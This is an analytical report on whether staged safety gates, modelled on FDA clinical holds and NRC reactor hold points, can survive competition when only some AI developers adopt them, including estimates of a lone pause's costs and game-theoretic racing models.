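# Whether staged safety gates survive competition when they bind only some AI developers

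## How clinical holds and reactor hold points bind every competitor

A staged gate is a point in a project at which work must stop until someone with authority accepts stated evidence that it is safe to continue. Regulators have long run such gates in fields where a mistake can hurt many people. In the United States, a company may not give a new drug to trial volunteers without first clearing review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), or load fuel into a new reactor without first clearing review by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Since 2023, several frontier developers, meaning companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability then available, have written similar gates for their own work. Most of these gates are unilateral, meaning that the developer imposes them on itself while its rivals remain free to continue. Drug trials and reactor start-ups fall under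 common rules, which apply the same standard with the same force to every company they cover. The difference matters because a developer that stops loses time that its competitors can use.

Every gate of this kind has four parts. The trigger is the event that closes the gate, such as an application to begin a trial or a reading on an instrument. The hold is the stop in work. The evidence is what the company must produce to show it can safely continue. The release decision is the act that lets work resume, or sometimes just the passing of a deadline.

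In the AI version, the trigger is usually a capability threshold. A developer might decide in advance that it needs stronger safeguards than it has for a model that can give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, or do much of the research behind its own successor. If tests show that a model has reached the threshold, the developer delays training or release until those safeguards exist. The evidence is the test results and a description of the safeguards, such as protection against theft of the model or filters against misuse. In a unilateral gate, the developer's own management decides whether to release the model.

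### A clinical hold, step by step

Before a drug trial can start, its sponsor, the company or institution responsible for it, must send the FDA an investigational new drug application (IND) with the trial plan, the names of the people who will run the trial and what the sponsor knows about the drug so far. According to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Tweaks IND Clinical Hold Policy As Number Of Holds Rises* (2018), the application takes effect 30 calendar days after the FDA receives it unless the agency imposes a clinical hold, and the FDA's drug centre reviews every original application within those 30 days for grounds to impose one. A full hold stops all the trials under the application. A partial hold stops some of them, or lets current trials continue but blocks new ones the sponsor wants to add.

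*Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010), section 312.42 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, defines a clinical hold as an order from the FDA to the sponsor to delay a proposed investigation or suspend an ongoing one. According to the FDA's *IND Application Procedures*, nobody may receive the drug if the trial has not begun. If the trial is under way, the sponsor may not recruit new subjects, and patients already in it should stop taking the drug unless the FDA specifically permits them to continue for their own safety.

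The FDA's grounds for a clinical hold depend on the trial's phase. It can stop a phase 1 trial, usually the first in humans, if subjects face an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, if the named investigators lack the training to run it, if the investigators' brochure on the drug is misleading or materially incomplete, or if the application contains too little information to assess the risk. It can also stop a trial for a life-threatening disease that excludes men or women who could still have children because the drug might harm their fertility or offspring. It can stop a phase 2 or 3 trial on any of these grounds, or if the trial's design is clearly too poor to meet its own objectives. The agency's examples of trials it could stop include one that would dose all its subjects at once although the product has a high potential for an unpredictable acute reaction.

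None of these grounds depends on how far ahead a rival is. A separate list covers studies that are not designed to be adequate and well controlled. The FDA may place such a study on hold if another drug for the same condition, available to the same patients, has shown a better balance of benefit and risk, so a competitor's success can block a study of a weaker drug. Some AI companies' safety policies also let a rival's conduct change the rule, but they allow it to loosen the rule.

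The FDA normally talks to the sponsor before ordering a hold, unless patients face immediate and serious risk. The agency reported in its guidance on responses to holds that discussion resolves most potential holds, particularly those over inadequate monitoring of patients. If discussion fails, the director of the reviewing division typically makes the order, by telephone if necessary, and the FDA sends a written explanation within 30 days. The sponsor must then address every deficiency listed in that letter. The FDA has 30 calendar days after receiving a complete response to decide whether it is satisfactory, and the trial can resume only after the agency gives the sponsor permission.

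A sponsor can begin a trial if 30 days pass without word from the FDA, but a trial placed on hold cannot proceed without the agency's permission. A sponsor that disagrees with a hold can ask for reconsideration through the agency's ombudsman, but it cannot restart the trial while the dispute continues. If all the trials under its application stay on hold for a year, the FDA may move the application to inactive status. The agency issues hundreds of hold letters every year, according to Pink Sheet.

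### From fuel loading to full power

A new American reactor must pass its most formal gate before any fuel is loaded. Unit 3 of the Vogtle plant in Georgia was the first to reach this gate under a combined licence, which covers both construction and operation (NRC, 2022). The licence, issued in February 2012, listed inspections, tests and analyses, each with a criterion for passing. Under the Atomic Energy Act and the NRC's own rule, 10 CFR 52.103(g), the Commission must find that these criteria are met before the plant can operate (Federal Register, 2022). Vogtle 3 had 398 items on its list, according to Southern Company's *Historic Nuclear Regulatory Commission 103(g) finding marks a critical step*. The operator, Southern Nuclear, finished submitting its evidence on 29 July 2022, and the NRC authorised fuel loading and operation on 3 August.

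After the Commission's finding, the regulator had a smaller role. Georgia Power, one of the plant's owners, noted in a statement carried by Utility Dive that Southern Nuclear needed no further NRC findings to load fuel or begin the start-up sequence. The licence still divided that sequence into stages, which were first criticality (when the chain reaction sustains itself), low-power tests, and power ascension (the climb to full output). Southern Nuclear had to run each set of tests and notify the NRC in writing when it had finished. The NRC acknowledged one such notice in *License Condition 2.D.(4)(d) Completion of Initial Criticality and Low-Power Tests*. Coleman (2023), in *Combined License (COL) License Condition 2.D.(5)(d) Completion of Power Ascension Tests*, gave notice for the final climb on 28 July 2023, almost a year after the finding. A duty to test and report is a weaker gate than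 a Commission finding, but it is still legally binding.

An older reactor is more instructive about literal hold points, where a plant stops partway through a power increase and waits. In March 2006 the NRC allowed Entergy, the operator of Vermont Yankee, to raise the plant's maximum thermal power by 20 per cent, from 1,593 to 1,912 megawatts. One worry was the steam dryer, a metal structure that removes water droplets from the steam on its way to the turbine. Dryers had cracked at other General Electric plants after similar increases, and the NRC's *Vermont Yankee Power Uprate Application* lists this as a concern.

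Licence condition 3.M, in the amendment that Ennis (2006) sent to Entergy in *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Station*, required the company to read 32 strain gauges on the steam lines every hour and to pause the power increase for 24 hours at 105, 110 and 115 per cent of the original power. At each pause, Entergy had to inspect the plant, evaluate the steam dryer and send the evaluation to the NRC. It could not raise power further until 96 hours after the NRC's project manager had confirmed receipt. *Staff Technical Basis for Continued Power Ascension of Vermont Yankee* (Manoly, 2006) described a second, finer layer of control in the plant's own test procedure, which limited the increase to 16 megawatts an hour and required a pause every 40 megawatts. The NRC had required Entergy to include hold points in such a procedure but left many of the details to the company.

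The stops therefore differed in legal standing:

| Stop | Where the duty came from | What ended the stop |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours at 105%, 110% and 115% of original power | Licence condition 3.M | 96 hours after the NRC confirmed receipt of the evaluation |
| 4 hours at each 40-megawatt step | Entergy's test procedure | Entergy's check of the plant data |
| 96 hours at each 80-megawatt plateau | Entergy's test procedure | Inspections and a dryer analysis, which NRC staff would examine |
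| Any reading at a warning limit, set at 80% of the fatigue limit | Entergy's monitoring plan, which condition 3.M made binding | An engineering evaluation that justified going on |
| Any safety concern on the part of NRC staff | A regulatory commitment by Entergy | Resolution of the concern |

In practice the warning limit was the main check on the power increase. The plant began raising power on 4 March 2006, and the next day the gauges on one steam line reached the limit at 105 per cent. Entergy completed its evaluation on 26 March, and on 31 March the NRC staff told the company that they had no safety concern about going to 110 per cent. On 6 April, at 112.5 per cent, the same steam line reached the limit again. The licence has no hold point at that level, so this stop, which lasted until 21 April, came from the monitoring plan.

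During the second stop, Entergy recalculated the stress on the dryer, raised its allowance for one source of error in its model from 15 to 25 per cent, and drew new limit curves that permitted stronger signals at the frequencies that had caused the trouble. Entergy had hit its own limit and then moved it, as a critic of self-regulation would predict, but the NRC staff reviewed the calculation with consultants from Argonne National Laboratory and did not object. They based that decision partly on the finding that if the signals rose to the new upper limit, the stress at the weakest spot would be 9,514 pounds per square inch, about 30 per cent below the engineering code's fatigue limit of 13,600.

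So the operator wrote much of the rule. While its application was pending, Entergy also proposed a licence condition on the dryer, after discussions with NRC staff. This seems to have done little harm, because Entergy could not relax the key parts of its plan (the size of the steps, the main performance criteria and the method for calculating them) without the NRC's prior approval, and because people outside the company read the data. An AI developer that adopts a gate unilaterally would have to find both of these safeguards somewhere else.

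### One standard, separate stops

Rivals in these industries do not usually stop together. A clinical hold is an order to one sponsor about that sponsor's trials, so a competitor with a safer drug can keep recruiting patients. The Vermont Yankee reactor stayed at 105 per cent power for most of March 2006 under licence conditions that applied only to that plant.

All competitors have to meet the same standard. Any sponsor's trial can be put on hold if it exposes people to unreasonable risk, and every reactor operator has to satisfy the same Commission that its plant is safe. A company under such a rule loses time when its own product or plan falls short, and a rival would gain little by skimping on safety work because it has to get past the same examiners. A unilateral gate instead delays the developer that tests hardest and takes the results most seriously, while a rival with an equally dangerous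 model and no gate loses no time.

Regulators occasionally stop a whole field. Around 2010, Pfizer, Janssen and Regeneron were testing antibodies (tanezumab, fulranumab and REGN475, respectively) that block nerve growth factor (NGF), a protein involved in pain. According to the FDA's *Background Materials* (2012), the agency learned in April 2010 of patients on tanezumab with dying bone in their joints, all of whom went on to have joint replacements. In June it put Pfizer's programmes in osteoarthritis and chronic low back pain on hold, but Janssen and Regeneron were free to continue. In December, Janssen reported bone death in the hip of a patient with no known history of osteoarthritis. Between December 2010 and January 2011, the FDA placed all three companies' applications on hold because the damage now looked like an effect of the whole class of drugs.

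One company's bad result had stopped its two competitors, but the hold did not hurt all three equally. Pfizer had run several large phase 3 studies. In Vivo Blog's *Post Christmas Pain* (2010) reported that Regeneron, by contrast, said in a filing that it had no trials of its drug enrolling or recruiting at the time. The hold also exempted studies in terminal cancer patients with severe pain from bone metastases, for whom the benefit might outweigh the risk.

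The companies had to explain the joint replacements, and the FDA asked Pfizer for rigorous data in support of some other cause. Janssen and Pfizer each set up an independent committee of experts to review the cases, and filed their responses in June and July 2011. The sponsors accepted that there was a danger signal but blamed it on the use of common anti-inflammatory painkillers alongside the antibodies. The FDA was unwilling to rely on that explanation alone, so it commissioned two reviews, one by its staff and one by an outside academic. On 12 March 2012 its advisory committee voted 21 to 0 to let research continue with precautions (Gaffney, 2012, *FDA Panel Recommends Restarting Testing of Controversial Pain Drugs*).

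The affair continued after the vote and lasted until 2015. An FDA briefing document (2021) shows that Pfizer's first new osteoarthritis trial was cleared on 28 August 2012, at a reduced maximum dose and only for patients who had failed other treatments. On 14 December the agency imposed a partial hold over a new safety signal: an anti-NGF antibody had caused adverse changes in the sympathetic nervous system of animals. The FDA again treated the signal as applying to the whole class. That hold lasted until 20 March 2015, apart from some weeks in 2013 when the agency lifted it by mistake. Pfizer's osteoarthritis programme therefore spent about 26 months on hold, three and a half months cleared, and another 27 months on hold.

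The later trials confirmed the suspicion, and the FDA's reviewers concluded that tanezumab causes joint destruction. They found about 2.4 more joint events per 100 patient-years at the lowest dose than with ordinary anti-inflammatory drugs, and some of the destruction occurred in joints that had looked healthy at the start.

A hold this broad required a hazard that plausibly belonged to the whole class, an agency that received safety reports from all three sponsors, and authority over each of them. Frontier models may well meet the first condition, since developers use broadly similar methods. A unilateral gate does not meet the other two. A developer that finds a dangerous behaviour in its own model can publish the finding, but its rivals decide for themselves whether to stop.

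### What makes the wait bearable

Patents, along with a common standard, help explain why drug companies put up with two-year stops. A patent keeps others from copying a product while its owner is still testing it. But the patent's term also runs during testing, when the company has nothing to sell. The USPTO's *Patent Term Extension for Delays at other Agencies under 35 U.S.C. 156* (2024) traces patent term extension, the remedy for this loss, to a 1984 act of Congress.

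*Extension of patent term*, section 156 of title 35 of the U.S. Code, divides a drug's regulatory review period into two segments. Testing runs from the day the IND takes effect to the filing of the marketing application, and approval runs from that filing to the agency's decision. The patent owner gets back half of the testing time and all of the approval time, counting only time after the patent issued and subtracting any time when the company did not act with due diligence. The extension cannot exceed five years, and the patent life left after approval, including the extension, cannot exceed fourteen.

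Suppose a drug spends six years in trials and eighteen months under review, all after the patent issued, and has nine years of patent left on approval. The owner recovers three years for the trials and one and a half for the review, which gives thirteen and a half years of protected sales. If ten years were left, the fourteen-year limit would reduce the extension to four years.

On the wording of the statute, a hold that interrupts a running programme counts as part of the testing segment, so a diligent company might recover half of it as extra patent term. A very long programme recovers none of it, because the extension is capped at five years. Pfizer filed its tanezumab IND in April 2004 and its complete marketing application in December 2019. Half of that span is nearly eight years, so the time on hold would probably have added nothing to Pfizer's extension even if the drug had been approved.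 Patents also leave a good deal of competition in place. Three companies had different antibodies against the same target, and no patent on one kept the other two out of clinical trials.

Reactor operators get no such compensation, but they seem to need it less. A plant that reaches full power some weeks late loses the sale of that electricity, but a competing plant cannot use those weeks to make its own electricity more desirable. The holds at Vermont Yankee cost even less, because the plant stayed at the power it had already reached. At 105 per cent, it was producing more than its old limit allowed.

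Being first can even be a burden. Some tests of Vogtle's reactor design are required only at the first plant, or the first three plants, of that type. The NRC excused Vogtle from three of these tests because they had already been done at Sanmen 1 and 2 and Haiyang 1 in China, so Vogtle benefited from coming later.

AI developers have little of this. They can patent methods, but a rival can reach the same capability by another method, much as three antibodies reached the same target. Section 156 restores lost patent time only for drugs, medical devices, and food and colour additives, so it does not cover general-purpose models. The reward for being first also appears to be much larger in AI than among power plants. Customers can switch to a model that a competitor releases during a pause, and a developer that uses its own models to build their successors may be set back by more than the weeks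 it spent waiting.

### Which developers an AI gate can miss

Clinical holds can apply to any sponsor that tests under an IND, and the licensing rules apply to every American power reactor. A gate on AI can miss some developers for three reasons, which need different remedies.

A voluntary gate binds only the developers that adopt it, and they can later rewrite or drop it. Entergy also drafted much of its own plan, but once the plan was in the licence, the company could no longer weaken the main parts on its own.

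The gate may also be a law with a threshold that excludes some developers. Legislators tend to decide which AI developers a law covers by using measurable stand-ins for danger, such as the computing power used to train a model or a company's annual revenue. A developer below the threshold has no obligations under it, even if more efficient methods have brought its model to the same capability. A law that applies only on public release also misses internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model inside the company, including to build its next models. The drug rules avoid much of this because they are triggered by giving an unapproved drug to a person, whether in a start-up's first trial or Pfizer's fortieth.

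Finally, a developer may be outside the regulator's jurisdiction. The NRC could accept test results from Sanmen, but it had no power to decide when Sanmen started up. The FDA has somewhat more reach, because a company that tests its drug abroad still needs the agency's approval to sell it in the United States. An AI regulator's leverage over a foreign developer would likewise depend on how much the developer needs access to that regulator's market. A developer that serves customers at home, or its own government, may not need that access at all.

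## What a pause costs a developer who takes it alone

A frontier developer that pauses while its rivals continue can lose sales, part of its lead, research speed and influence over the rest of the field. One pause rarely causes all of these losses. For example, a developer that delays a training run can keep selling its existing models, and one that doesn't release a finished model can still use it for its own research.

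### Sales, and bills that keep arriving

The best sales figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and listed its shares in November 2026. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, reported from its draft prospectus that new models drive customer usage and therefore revenue. Anthropic also wrote there that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is inherent to staying at the frontier.

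The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45 per cent in three months. That is about $7.8 billion every six weeks. A pause in training puts little of this money at immediate risk, because customers still pay for existing models, but it may delay growth. If all growth depended on new models, a six-week pause would delay growth by six weeks and reduce sales in a quarter like that one by about 16 per cent, or $2.6 billion. The loss would be smaller if customers kept finding new uses for old models, and larger if they left for a rival and stayed there.

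Some evidence on how customers behave comes from thezvi, who considered 45 per cent a weak result by Anthropic's standards, attributed it partly to the quality of rivals' models at the time, and expected a recovery after Claude Opus 5.5 came out in September. If that is right, customers leave quickly when a rival has a better model but also return quickly, and much of the loss from a short pause would be temporary.

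A developer that pauses must still pay for the computing power it has contracted. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once all the contracted computing power is available, which the company expected in December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. At that rate, six weeks costs about $4.3 billion whether or not a new model is in training. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that slow growth could leave the company short of cash because revenue depends on customer usage while many infrastructure costs are fixed.

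A paused developer can still use its chips to serve customers or do safety research. Anthropic could also afford a pause, since it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. A developer with similar commitments and less money would find the same pause much harder.

### Six weeks out of a two-month lead

A developer's lead is the time a rival needs to reach the leader's current capability. If a developer with a two-month lead stops completely for six weeks and its rival does not slow down, the lead shrinks to less than three weeks.

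Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* put the growth of the best score at about 15 points a year, and Epoch estimated 14 in September 2026. At these rates, the two-month lead is worth about 2.4 points, and the six-week pause reduces it by 1.6 to 1.7 points. The median time at the top of the index has been about seven weeks, only about a week longer than the pause. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called a delay of this length "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

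A developer that pauses can lose less time than the pause lasts. If it delays a large training run, it can keep running small experiments and preparing data, then use the results when it resumes. If this work preserves a third of normal progress, a six-week pause sets the developer back four weeks, and it keeps nearly five weeks of its lead. The one-third figure is only an illustration, but the delay that Anthropic announced in November 2026 was partial in this way, since it applied to pretraining, the first stage of building a model.

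Keeping a new model out of internal research also sets a developer back by less than the length of the pause, because researchers still have the previous model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated from inside Anthropic that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times and adds that around 80 per cent of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. At the central estimate, if last year's pace was 1, the current pace is 2 and AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase. A developer that went back to year-old models would then work at 1.2, or 60 per cent of its current pace. Six weeks at that pace would set it back by 2.4 weeks.

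Giving up only the newest model should set a developer back much less. Anthropic plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in capability research (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). If the new model would have made that research a fifth faster, the wait delays it by a little over two days.

The loss can also grow after the pause ends. If a developer's pace depends on how good its own models are, a six-week pause leaves it six weeks behind its old schedule from then on, and those six weeks represent more lost capability as research speeds up. Six weeks of progress is about 1.7 index points at today's rate and would be 3.3 at twice that rate. The delay itself can also lengthen if a rival uses its lead to win customers and spends the revenue on more computing power.

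Anthropic appears to take this seriously. By thezvi's account, the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to achieve recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors that then do the same. The evidence for compounding is still limited, though. METR's doubling comes from one company and one kind of task, and Epoch's index shows no such acceleration. Its later estimate of yearly growth is slightly lower than its earlier one.

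### Influence, trust and safety knowledge

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued for staying in front partly because of the influence it gives a company over its rivals. In what he calls a "race to the top", one company shows that a responsible practice is workable, and its rivals copy it because they compete for the same staff and customers. In his view, this works best from first place, but he conceded that it works to some extent from further back, and that a company in front speeds up the whole field.

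These concessions weaken the argument that a developer should refuse to pause in order to keep its influence. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, pointed out that a company can improve its rivals' safety practices from second place or joint first, and doubted that spreading practices he considers inadequate justifies racing towards superintelligence. A developer whose lead shrinks from two months to three weeks has probably lost very little influence, though one that stops for years might lose most of it.

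A pause can itself attract recruits. Amodei wrote that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He claims those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. thezvi liked the idea but suspected that some candidates name the practice to fit in. Amodei gave no count of these recruits, so the size of the gain is unknown.

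Investors' trust is just as hard to measure. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced its delay, but Tech Trenches noted that MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy. The rise still suggests that investors saw no great loss in a six-week delay. Tech Trenches also objected that nobody outside the company had seen the original start date or could check the new one. Outsiders have less trust in a pause they cannot verify, and rivals have little reason to respond with a pause of their own.

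Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, even if Anthropic's own models had done no harm, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. A developer that prevents an accident therefore protects its rivals' business as well as its own, but it is still exposed to accidents at companies that did not pause.

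How much a pause adds to safety knowledge depends on how the developer uses the time. A developer that merely waits for six weeks gets six weeks of ordinary safety work. Wang and Soni reported that about 6 per cent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July. If a paused developer raised that share to 25 per cent for six weeks, it would put as much computing power into safety as it would in 25 ordinary weeks. The findings would probably not grow in proportion, because the developer would not gain ideas or researchers along with the computing power.

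Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" in January 2026 to the question of whether he would call for a pause that all his rivals were certain to join. Amodei agreed, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Racing to Ruin*. Several economic models are meant to explain why developers who would welcome a joint pause would each lose too much by pausing alone.

### A lead as a budget for safety

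*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works. Here *e* measures enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

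Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, so each team chooses

*s* = μ/(*en*), or 1 if that is smaller.

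With two teams, μ = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, the chance is 80 per cent. If the two teams dislike each other half as much, neither cuts its safety.

A more informative case for pauses is one in which everyone knows everyone's capability and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team must choose a level just below *s* − Δ. It prefers this to losing if *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), its payoff from the leader's win. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most Δ/*e* without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. With a lead of 0.3, that limit is 0.3 if enmity *e* is 1 and 0.6 if enmity is 0.5. The limit shrinks with the lead, so the leader has little room for caution in a close race.

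In the two-team example with μ = 1 and *e* = 1, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds when the teams know each other's capabilities, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts its safety to stay ahead.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses only once, so no team can respond when a rival stops, as Fudenberg and Koh point out. The model also does not represent calendar time, so it cannot estimate what a developer loses by pausing for a month. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result. It finds that the prospect of coming second makes players race however large the shared catastrophe would be, which, if true, would mean that better evidence of danger would never slow anyone.

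### The price of one more month

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models developers who respond to danger, so it can be used to estimate how much a month of delay must improve safety before a developer accepts it. The race covers a takeoff period that begins with a model that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of *N* developers, three in the main case, chooses a share *x* of its computing power for capability research and keeps to it for the whole period. Safety research gets 5 per cent, and customers get the rest.

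**Time.** *T*(*x*) is the number of months that a developer needs at research share *x*. Gan takes 18 months at a share of 50 per cent as the racing pace. With the numbers of the main case filled in, the formula for any other share is

2^(*T*/12) = 1 + √(0.5/*x*) × (2^1.5 − 1).

The 12 is the assumed number of months in which research capacity at a fixed share doubles, and 1.5 is the racing period in years. A developer that halves its share to 25 per cent needs 22.1 months, only about four more than at 50 per cent. The difference is small because its computing power keeps growing and because research has diminishing returns, so halving computing power does not halve the pace.

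The hazard is the monthly rate of catastrophe, given that none has occurred yet. Part of it comes from having a model of a given capability, and part from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows. Safety knowledge lowers both. In the main case, a year of ordinary safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. *H*(*x*) is the hazard added up over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). Racing gives an *H* of 1.39, and so a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe.

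**The value of a month.** Delay gives safety knowledge time to build up, but it also adds months spent with dangerous models. *V* is the net amount by which one more month of delay lowers *H*. It equals *H*′(*x*)/τ(*x*), where *H*′ is the hazard added and τ the number of months saved, each per unit of a small rise in the research share. At the racing pace, *V* is 0.083. If all three developers took one more month, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 73 per cent.

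**The stakes.** A developer that survives owns a company worth *B*, and the winner of the commercial contest also gets a prize Π. Future money loses value at a rate *r* of 0.25 per cent a month. The sensitivity of the contest, κ, determines how much a head start matters: each month ahead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ. Gan fits κ at 0.075, so a month multiplies the odds by about 1.08 and a year by 2.5. Finally, π is the prize's share of everything at stake, Π/(Π + *NB*), and has nothing to do with circles. It is one half in the main case, where the prize is three times *B*. A developer with a chance *p* of winning has the payoff

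e^(−average *H*) × e^(−*rT*) × (Π*p* + *B*),

which multiplies the chance of survival, the discount for waiting and the expected reward. The average is over all *N* developers, because a catastrophe at any one of them destroys the value of every company.

Now let one developer in a level race consider a month's delay. Its own *H* falls by *V*, but that counts for only one *N*th of the average, so the shared danger falls by *V*/*N*. On the other side, the developer loses *r* through discounting. It also loses some chance of the prize. That chance was 1/*N*, and a month's delay lowers it by κ(1/*N*)(1 − 1/*N*). Multiplying by the prize and dividing by the reward the developer expected before, Π/*N* + *B*, gives a proportional loss of κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*. The developer accepts the month if *V*/*N* is at least *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*, and multiplying both sides by *N* gives the condition

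*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Under a common rule all the developers delay together. The danger falls by the whole of *V*, nobody's chance of the prize changes, and the only cost left is discounting, so the condition is

*V* ≥ *r*.

With three developers, *Nr* is 0.75 per cent a month and κ(*N* − 1)π is 7.5 per cent. A racing developer therefore accepts another month's pause only if it lowers *H* by at least 8.3 per cent, while 0.25 per cent is enough under a common rule. The first threshold is 33 times the second. The racing developer's threshold rises with the number of developers, from 5.0 per cent with two to 8.3 with three and 10.6 with four.

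Gan computes how fast the developers go in each case:

| Arrangement | Share of computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing developers | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing developers | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five racing developers | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three developers, with a prize that does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
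| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

A research share of 0.06 per cent is close to a halt, so the common rule that brings the risk down to 6 per cent is much stricter than a six-week pause. A rule that could add no more than a year would leave the risk at 47 per cent.

Racing is riskier than a common rule because developers compete for a prize and because each ignores part of the danger its own research adds. The prize's share of the gap depends on which cause is removed first. In the table, removing the prize first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 per cent, which suggests that the prize accounts for most of the gap. If each developer first had to count all the danger its research adds, while still competing for the prize, the risk would fall to 33 per cent, and the prize would account for only 39 per cent of the gap.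 Averaged over both orders, its share is 65 per cent. The two causes multiply each other, because a developer that bears a third of the danger it creates responds three times as strongly to anything it can gain from speed.

Complete openness would remove both. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each developer's research would advance all of them and increase the danger for all. In the model, they then slow to the pace of the common rule without being ordered to. Gan acknowledges that actual releases come late and leave things out. Foreign rivals can also read them.

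### When only one developer slows down

A short pause does a developer little harm in this model. A developer two months ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 37 per cent chance of winning the prize, and losing six weeks of that lead reduces the chance to 34 per cent. When all the developers are level, the better odds of survival almost make up for a delay of that size, because each developer has already chosen the speed at which a small change makes no difference to its payoff.

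Long restraint is another matter. Gan holds one developer at a lower research share for the whole takeoff period, lets the other two choose their best response, and compares the result with a rule that holds all three at the same share:

| Restrained developer's research share | Rivals' share in response | Catastrophe probability, one developer restrained | Catastrophe probability, all restrained | Part of the common rule's gain achieved alone |
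|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

When one developer nearly halts, the risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent, a large effect for a single company. Most of the reduction comes from that developer's own slowdown. If the two rivals had stayed at 50 per cent research, the risk would still have fallen to about 61 per cent, because the developer that slowed had accounted for a third of the danger. The rivals' response lowers the risk by only about four more points.

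A developer that pauses alone finishes after 69 months while its rivals finish after 20, and its chance of winning the prize drops from one third to about 1 per cent. Under the payoff formula, its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, even after counting its better odds of survival, while each rival's payoff roughly doubles. Under a common rule, all three payoffs would more than triple. Every developer would therefore gain from the rule, but without it, each does best by letting another stop first.

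When one developer pauses, its rivals may slow down or speed up. If the race is nearly level, they slow down when the prize is large enough that Π/*B* exceeds *N*(*N* − 2), and speed up when it is smaller. The pause gives each rival a better chance of winning. A further head start then adds more to that chance, which favours speed. But each rival also expects a larger reward, so the same addition is worth proportionally less to it, which favours caution. The second effect is stronger when the prize is large.

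With two developers the threshold is zero, so the rival always slows a little. With three the threshold is 3, which equals the ratio in the main case, so the others do not respond to a slight slowdown by one developer. With four, the others would slow only if the prize were worth more than eight times *B*. A lone pause is therefore less likely to spread as the number of developers grows, although four developers in this calibration already race at the maximum and could not speed up further.

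### How much rests on the inputs

The 18 months and the 75 per cent are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not estimates from data. Gan also assumed that racing developers put half their computing power into research, and set the strength of the contest, κ, to make this the best choice for each of them. The hurdle of 8.3 per cent therefore follows from the assumed speed, and nobody has measured how much a month's head start is worth in the market.

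The gap between racing and a common rule shrinks if AI is less dangerous. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent, a racing developer's hurdle is 1.7 per cent a month, about seven times the hurdle under the common rule, and the rule lowers the risk from 25 to 4 per cent. The prize then explains 44 per cent of the gap on average. Below a probability of about 11.8 per cent, the fit fails because discounting and the shared danger push developers past 50 per cent research even without a prize. Surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, but these do not assume a full-speed takeoff, and Gan argues that the probability in that case should be higher.

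Short takeoff periods cause a different failure, in which no value of κ makes 50 per cent research the best choice. This happens if a takeoff at full speed takes less than about 13 months. The same total danger is then packed into fewer months, so each extra month spent with a dangerous model carries more risk. At 50 per cent research, this exposure cancels 2.6 points of a month's value in an 18-month takeoff and 6.4 points in a 9-month one, while the value of the added safety knowledge hardly changes. With κ kept at 0.075, developers in a 9-month or 12-month takeoff still race, putting 95 per cent of their computing power into research, the most the model allows.

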